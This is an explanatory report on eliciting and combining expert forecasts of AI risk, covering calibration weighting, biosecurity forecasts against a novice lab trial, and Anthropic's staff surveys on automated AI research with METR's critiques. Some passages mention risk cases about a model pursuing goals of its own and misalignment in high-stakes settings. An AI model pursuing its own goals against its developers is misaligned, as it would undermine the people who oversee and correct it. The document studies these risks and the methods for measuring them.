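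Ten scores for the same new model all depend on how strong that model is, so they aren't ten separate tests of an expert. Suppose the model is unexpectedly strong, and all ten results fall between an expert's 50th and 95th percentiles. All of the expert's 90% ranges contain the true result, but the calibration score is only 0.001, worse than Expert A's, because the formula treats one underestimate of the model's strength as ten independent errors. The organisers can reduce this problem by using results from different models, testers and months. They should also prefer seeds with scheduled dates, which avoid the distortion from impatience that Hoga and Lehmann describe.

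Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if there are no more than 35 real questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. Colson and Cooke found no relationship between the number of seed questions and how well weighting worked, but their studies had only 7 to 17.

Even a large set of good seed questions may not identify the right people to ask about an unprecedented event. Someone who accurately predicts next month's benchmark scores may know nothing about how criminals would use the model. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which the experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. This matters when an attack is split into steps, because each step's probability depends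 on the steps before it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy didn't predict people's views on long-run risk.

For forecasts of the next hacking test, organisers who have 15 or more varied seed questions could try weighting experts by their performance on those questions. For forecasts of a catastrophe decades away, they should weight the experts equally. Either way, they can calculate both results and, if the difference would change the decision, find out which experts are causing it.

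### Reporting disagreement

Suppose the thirteen panellists estimate how many of the 100 companies the criminal group would break into. Six answer 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the other seven answer 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55 and 60. The mean is about 30, which nobody believes. The median is 40, but if the panellist who answered 40 had answered 5 instead, the median would be 7.

A confidence interval for the mean would make things worse. Many readers would take it for the range of expert opinion, but it would run from about 15 to 44 and contain only one of the thirteen estimates.

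A short report could avoid all this:

> On 5 December 2026, thirteen panellists estimated how many of 100 defended companies the group would break into. Six said between 3 and 7, because they expect security staff to notice an intruder quickly. Seven said between 40 and 60, because they expect staff to miss or ignore most alerts. Both sets of panellists say a test with a security team on duty would change their minds. We will ask again after such a test or a confirmed attack of this kind, or by 5 June 2027 at the latest.

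The decision-maker now knows that the disagreement is about security staff and that a test could help resolve it. The full version should show every estimate as a dot on a line, with that person's range around it, because a panel can agree on a best guess even when every member is very unsure. It should also give the main reasons on each side in the panellists' own terms, even if only one person holds a view. The lone expert at 30% in the earlier example may have seen something the other three haven't.

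The date matters because AI changes quickly. A panel that met in May 2026 could not have known about the Zero Energy results, but its estimate, if undated, could still appear in a board paper in December. The events that trigger a new round should be specific enough for a junior employee to notice, such as the price per attempt falling below $20 or the release of an equally capable model that anyone can download.

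### Keeping caution out of the number

Caution belongs in the threshold for action, which is the probability of a loss above which a precaution is worth its cost. For a precaution that costs *C* and fully averts a loss of *L*, the threshold is *C*/*L*. If a delay costs $5 million and an attack would cost $100 million, the threshold is 5%. If the delay only halved the chance of the attack, it would avert half the expected loss, so the threshold would double to 10%.

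This rule gives a reason to use the mean of the experts' probabilities. If the decision-maker thinks the four experts at the start of this section are equally likely to be right, the expected loss is the average of $0.1 million, $1 million, $5 million and $30 million, which is $9 million. That justifies the $5 million delay. Using the geometric mean of odds instead would give an expected loss of only $2.1 million. If the experts aren't equally likely to be right, the delay is still worthwhile as long as the expert who said 30% has more than about an 11% chance of being right, with the remaining probability shared equally among the other three. It therefore makes sense to question that expert closely before deciding.

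The choice of average matters so much here because the threshold is low. For two experts, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds can easily fall on different sides of 5%, although Tammet and colleagues prove that they always fall on the same side of 50%.

People who fear blame for missing a danger may want to add a safety margin to their probability, but others may add one too. Suppose the precaution costs $2 million, so that the threshold is 2%, but the board chooses to act at 1% to be careful. An expert who believes the probability is 0.6% doubles it to 1.2% to be safe. The board takes the precaution, although 0.6% is below even its cautious threshold. Together, the two margins have lowered the real threshold to 0.5%, as if the attack would cost $400 million, a figure that nobody chose and that doesn't appear in the report.

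Margins also multiply when a panel splits a question into steps. If an expert raises the probability of each of three steps by a fifth, the final estimate rises by 73%.

Padding an estimate to encourage caution in one decision can make another decision less cautious. Suppose an expert raises the estimate of what attackers could do with a model, hoping to delay its release. If the developer also uses that estimate to decide whether to give security companies early access, the higher number strengthens the case for releasing the model to more people. If experts report the probability they actually believe, the board can use it for both decisions and set a separate threshold for each.

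### The case for leaving probabilities aside

In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, Lohn proposes that experts separate certainty from ignorance. He argues that most of the uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability describes it poorly. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

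The answers could show that experts disagree about something other than what their probabilities suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned experts, the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could still have the same certainty, 0.05%, that a catastrophe will happen. The sceptics might be 49.95% certain that it won't and ignorant about the remaining 50%. The concerned experts might be only 0.15% certain that it won't and ignorant about the remaining 99.8%. They would then disagree only about the evidence *against* a catastrophe. Nobody asked them, so we don't know whether they believed this.

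Such answers are difficult to combine. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on how they assign the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses. In the table, "Belief" is the combined certainty that a catastrophe will happen, and "Plausibility" is 100% minus the combined certainty that it won't.

| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
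|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Where the experts contradict each other, Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules are meant for experts with independent evidence, and people who have read the same reports about AI don't have that. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests a version of the logarithmic averaging described above.

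Dempster's rule can also give strange results. Suppose one expert is 99% certain of a catastrophe, another is 99% certain that there won't be one, and each leaves 1% for ignorance. The rule discards 98% of the possible combinations as contradictory. The remaining combinations give each outcome almost 50% and leave only half a percent for ignorance, even though the experts disagree almost completely. Lohn acknowledges that combination rules can give varied and even paradoxical answers, and calls this an important shortcoming.

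A decision based on these estimates can depend on which formula the analyst uses to convert them to a single probability. The last row of the table has a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If a precaution is worthwhile above 5%, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the threshold. One common method, which Tammet and colleagues describe, is to split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. This gives 17.5%, which would justify the precaution. Lohn's own formula leaves the ignorance out and gives 4.2%, which would not.

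Lohn's main aim is to communicate risk better, and his two extra questions take little effort to add to any survey. Organisers can learn much the same thing with ordinary probabilities by asking experts how far their estimates would move after a particular test. Suppose two experts both say 25%, but depending on the result, one would move to 24% or 27% and the other to 5% or 60%. The second expert is much less sure of the 25%, and the organisers also learn which test to run.

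## Two biology studies that checked the forecasts

In 2025, biology experts made two sets of forecasts about AI that researchers could soon check. One panel expected that AI would not match leading virologists on a written test until after 2030, but it did so within months. Another panel expected AI to make beginners far more successful at laboratory work, but AI made no clear difference in the trial that tested this.

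### A written test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments. Virology experts developed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

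| What the experts assumed | Median risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against misuse of AI models and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% applies only to the influenza scenario, so it doesn't show that safeguards would cancel the risk in the VCT scenario.

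In the two middle rows, the experts put the risk slightly lower if AI let half of all non-experts make a live virus than if it scored high on the VCT, a written test, even though the first would be a far more direct danger. The difference may be due to chance. Some experts may also have thought that an AI as good as a team of virologists would mostly help skilled attackers. But many experts seem to have taken a high VCT score as a sign that AI could give a lot of practical help.

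The median respondent expected AI to reach the VCT threshold after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, then compared AI with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025. AI could probably also answer long questions about biological threats well by then, which was another capability in the survey.

An expert who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% must have thought an early pass unlikely. If there were no risk without the capability, the implied chance of the capability would be 20%, because 0.20 × 1.5% = 0.3%. Any risk without it would make that chance lower. After learning about o3, such an expert should have raised the 0.3% estimate most of the way to 1.5%.

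It isn't clear that experts did. Later in 2025 the institute surveyed a panel of 77 about a similar disaster in 2028, and the median forecast was again 0.3%, although the o3 result was public by then. Some panelists may not have heard about that result, and the panel was not identical to the earlier one. Or people who imagine AI passing a hard test may picture a more powerful system than the one that eventually passes it.

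### A trial with 153 beginners

The panel of 77 also forecast the results of a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Earlier public studies of AI help with hands-on biology were short or had at most ten participants.

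The study randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

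Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| **All three** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

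The last row shows the trial's main measure, on which four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other group. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

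The table also gives a real example of the error from multiplying separate estimates. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three tasks gives 1.2% (0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12), but 6.6% of the group completed all three. People who were good at one task were probably good at the others, and nobody could attempt the virus before succeeding with the cells.

The trial covered only part of what a real attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did each task separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members might welcome a finding of little effect, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

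### What the forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what share of people a panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted would complete all three core tasks. The table also includes the figures that Hong and colleagues assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

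| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Researchers' planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group in the table expected AI to help substantially, including the trial's designers, who had used expert advice and pilot tests to plan it.

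The panel's 12% forecast for the internet group may have been right. At that rate, about nine people would succeed on average, and five or fewer would succeed roughly 9% of the time. But at the 27% rate forecast for the AI group, about 21 would succeed on average, and the chance of four or fewer succeeding would be around one in a million.

Far fewer people succeeded with AI than the panel expected, but the trial doesn't rule out the panel's view of how much AI helps in relative terms. Going from 12% to 27% multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show whether AI made a modest difference.

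The virologists misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI. They expected 30% of people to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

The evidence that superforecasters are better than virologists at this kind of question is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's and got a p-value of 0.065, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. The p-value for the internet group was 0.179. The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the experts was weaker still, with p-values of 0.239 for the AI group and 0.727 for the internet group. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three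 groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples.

Their ranking of individuals offers a little more support. They scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. But Parry and colleagues tried several cut-offs before choosing 15. Also, because all the questions concerned one trial, anyone who habitually gives low forecasts would have done well. The superforecasters would have come last if 40% of the AI group had succeeded.

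### How the result changed estimates of risk

The panel also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result of the trial and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

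That change is small compared with the panel's disagreement. Before the result, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately gave only slightly lower estimates than the others, with a median of 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

Forecasters could have considered the evidence and still left their estimates unchanged. The definition of the outbreak includes laboratory accidents, and a forecaster may think that skilled scientists are a greater danger than beginners. Someone who attributes a tenth of the risk to beginners could halve that part and lower the total by only 5%.

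Even so, the forecasters considered the trial relevant. When asked to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they raised their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate rose to 1.3%. A decision-maker can compare these answers with the next trial, although people's real reactions may be smaller than the ones they predict.

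The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together in the follow-up survey. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the result, so social pressure may explain some of the convergence.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The most obvious explanation for the VCT forecasts is that the experts didn't know how fast AI was improving. Most panels have underestimated AI on written tests, and the generalist forecasters in this study did no better than the biologists. But this doesn't explain why the trial's forecasters expected too much of AI, since people who underrate it should also expect it to be of little use in a laboratory. News that came out between the two surveys may have raised expectations. A researcher who helped run the trial notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions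 in their own specialties (METR, 2026). A forecaster who had just read that could easily expect the same model to turn a beginner into a competent technician.

Experts can also forget what beginners find hard. The internet group is the clearest evidence because it didn't use AI, and the virologists still overestimated its success by more than 23 percentage points. The specialists who advised on the trial didn't think every task was easy, but they seem to have misjudged which ones would stop a beginner. More people grew cells successfully than the researchers had expected, while assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder.

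Fear explains the two sets of errors less well. Forecasters inclined to alarm should have expected AI to pass the VCT early and to provide a lot of practical help. Fear could still have raised the trial forecasts, since biosecurity experts have professional reasons to take the threat seriously. To test this, organisers would need to know which result each forecaster hoped for. Another possible explanation is that forecasters overestimate treatment effects in general. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that they tend to do so for social science experiments.

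A weak link between written tests and practical work explains more of the pattern than any of these. The VCT gives a model precise technical questions written by someone who knows which details matter, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

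The participants made a mistake similar to the forecasters'. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it was helping less.

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this with eight sets of tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

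The beginners' lack of manual skill may be only part of the reason for that contrast, because the AI also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks show that only 29 used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, of whom 12 succeeded.

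The success rate for the manual part of the task was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Some people who chose wrongly might also have failed by hand, so 41% could be too high for the whole group. But the models often gave wrong answers at a step that required no manual skill. People had expected better answers because of the VCT scores, so part of the gap was a difference in performance between two kinds of written problem.

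We can't tell from the final success rate how much each explanation contributed. The rate depends on the model's knowledge, what the beginner asked, whether the beginner recognised a bad answer, and how well they worked by hand. A forecaster could have misjudged any of these. The VCT and trial surveys also took place at different times, and forecasters estimated a date in one and a success rate in the other.

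Organisers could learn more from the next trial by asking the same panel for three forecasts: how well AI will do on a written version of the task, how many beginners will succeed without AI, and how many will succeed with it. A panellist who gets the first two right but the third wrong has probably misjudged how people use AI. Recording how often each panellist uses current AI systems would also help.

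### What has changed since the trial

The trial tested models from summer 2025, and companies released four new ones during its eight weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the transcripts and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the AI group's success rate on the DNA task. Sixty of the group's 77 people got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded by hand, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, raising the success rate from 16% to 32%. The calculation assumes that the people who received bad advice were as capable as the others, which may be too generous, and it covers only one of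 the three core tasks.

Researchers also disagree about how long a lack of manual skill will hold beginners back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques in days or weeks, while the judgement to solve unfamiliar problems takes years. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but fewer than one in five completed either of the other core tasks.

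In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting laboratory data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (OpenAI) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still fell short in some areas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which included a laboratory project with harmless organisms, but only in simulation.

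Automation could make a beginner's manual skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and operate the equipment. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still set up the laboratory, prepared supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The work doesn't show that a beginner could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous.

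None of these results replaces a new trial with beginners. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range given that the success rate in a group of 77 could easily be three percentage points higher or lower by chance. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and 7% looks low if bad advice was a major obstacle.

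In its account of the trial, METR recommends running such studies about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still reflect how much models help in practice. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Most release decisions will therefore rely on a trial of older models. Organisers who include the 2025 result in an evidence pack should ask panellists how much they think has changed since.

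## When a company surveys its own staff

A company that has no time for a trial can ask the people who already use the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its safety policy set extra requirements for any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company had used automated tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026).

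### Sixteen answers

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

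The staff also estimated how much the model increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times their output without it. The mean in an earlier survey about Opus 4.5 was higher, at more than three times, according to a comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. Opus 4.6 was the better model, but the earlier survey had asked only heavy users, while the new one deliberately included people in ordinary research and maintenance roles. The choice of respondents seems to have affected the mean more than the change of model.

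Anthropic openly called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Wrongly concluding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold would have changed little, however. Crossing it would have required a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic chose to publish a report on those risks anyway.

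### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains its main criticisms of the survey. The review covers the company's February risk report, which used the same result.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result could have been 0 of 16 even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%. METR rated this a significant problem and suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

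METR considered the survey's wording a minor problem. The title included "ASL 4", the name of the company's next safety level, and the opening line said the survey was a main input on ruling that level in or out. METR didn't object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but thought the title and opening might encourage answers that ruled the level out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and that heading could also have anchored people on a low view of the model.

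The company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR was concerned that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone strongly, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

Following up only on the alarming answers biases the result, even when nobody feels any pressure, because it can correct mistakes in one direction only. Imagine that 4 of 16 people think replacement is likely and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. Six people will then have ticked "likely", three of them by mistake, and ten will have ticked "unlikely", one of them by mistake. If the organisers question only the six, they correct three mistakes and count three people who think replacement is likely, whereas if they question everyone, they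 get the true figure of four.

METR also called the small sample a minor weakness. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said "unlikely" the first time, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. With five of the 16 disagreeing, as in the original answers, the range is 11% to 59%.

The reported 0 of 16 was not quite right either. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, but "was clearly answering something different". METR's original review rated this a significant problem and proposed saying instead that one person had not directly answered and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR left the point out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report, but METR (2026) recommends that people read the original.

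Another objection was that the survey used the replacement of researchers as its threshold, so even perfect answers would have missed a danger below it. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the direction of research would not have replaced the researchers, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important field. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

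### Why METR doubts self-reports

METR's other significant criticism of the survey was that people are poor judges of what AI does for their work. METR based this on a randomised trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But AI had made them about 20% slower, as Becker, Rush and colleagues recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026).

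A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 120 minutes with it but felt like 80, so the developers overrated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their median estimate of doubled productivity would mean an actual increase of about a third. However, the trial used the tools of early 2025, and people who work with AI agents all day may have become better at judging them. The developers were also estimating their own speed, whereas the Anthropic survey asked people to predict what a model could do after three months of improvements. That is harder, and METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from staff who had spent little time with the model.

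Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with a larger group and newer tools, but AI had become so useful that more developers refused to take part rather than do any tasks without it. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but say the new data are very weak evidence of how much more.

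Because a controlled comparison was so hard to run, METR went back to asking people, and in May 2026 it published a survey about AI use around March (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures and regards surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The gap also shows that "How much more productive are you?" combines at least two questions, one about speed and one about value.

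### What "four times" means

Anthropic's next staff estimate was much higher. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the figure in Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what it meant by productivity.

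A reported fourfold gain from AI could mean that AI was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration. It could also mean that employees would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, which could be true even if the company benefited little. For example, an engineer might ask a model for twenty charts when she needed only two and would have drawn only those two without AI. Drawing all twenty herself would have taken much longer, but she didn't need the other eighteen.

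The difference matters because Anthropic had begun to use a threshold based on whether AI had doubled the overall pace of progress. Greenblatt offers a rough formula for converting the researchers' speed-up, *L*, into overall progress:

Overall speed-up = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't supply more of it. The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. If *L* is 4, overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. For it to be twice as fast, *L* must be about 5.3.

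Anthropic had said that a doubling would need a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it saw. Greenblatt is unsure of his exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a doubling would need an *L* of between 3.7 and 21, and even the highest of these values is well below 40. He suggests that the staff survey may mostly have captured a general impression, in which case the company should have said so.

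He himself guessed that AI made the staff about 1.55 times as fast, in the first sense. He wanted an outside group to survey employees, and was more interested in people who understood the different meanings of productivity than in a representative sample.

### The November assessment

Between August and October 2026, METR took a closer look at whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

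The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The most thorough investigation of the question still relied on expert opinion, because that figure is a subjective judgement about evidence the public can't see.

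The staff's own estimates had risen again. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra estimated a similar labour speed-up, perhaps 10 times, by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Her figure is higher than Greenblatt's 5.3 partly because she assumes that ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. She calls her estimate very uncertain, so the match with the polls could be a coincidence.

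Outside experts who distrust staff reports can be wrong too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, the employees were right to be enthusiastic, though nobody should take the number 12 literally.

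METR also compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Like "below 50%" in the staff survey, "not yet by a factor of 2" tells readers that the estimate is below a threshold but not how far below.

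METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, as Cotra reports. Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based partly on what it expected from future models.

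Counting expectations lets a company act before it has proof, which is useful because proof is hard to get. But an expectation is a forecast, and outsiders can score it only if they know which model it concerns, how fast the company expects progress to be, and how confident the company is.

### Whose interests, whose evidence

In February, Anthropic wrote the survey, chose the respondents from its own staff, questioned five of them again and summarised the result. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of its safety policy made the final decision, after another internal team had criticised the assessment. Everyone who handled the survey before the release therefore had a stake in the outcome, though this doesn't show that anyone slanted an answer.

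Outside reviewers have interests as well. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November work. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

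The company's control over what METR publishes has varied. It could veto the review of the February report, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. For a test of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The company could again veto an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but didn't. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

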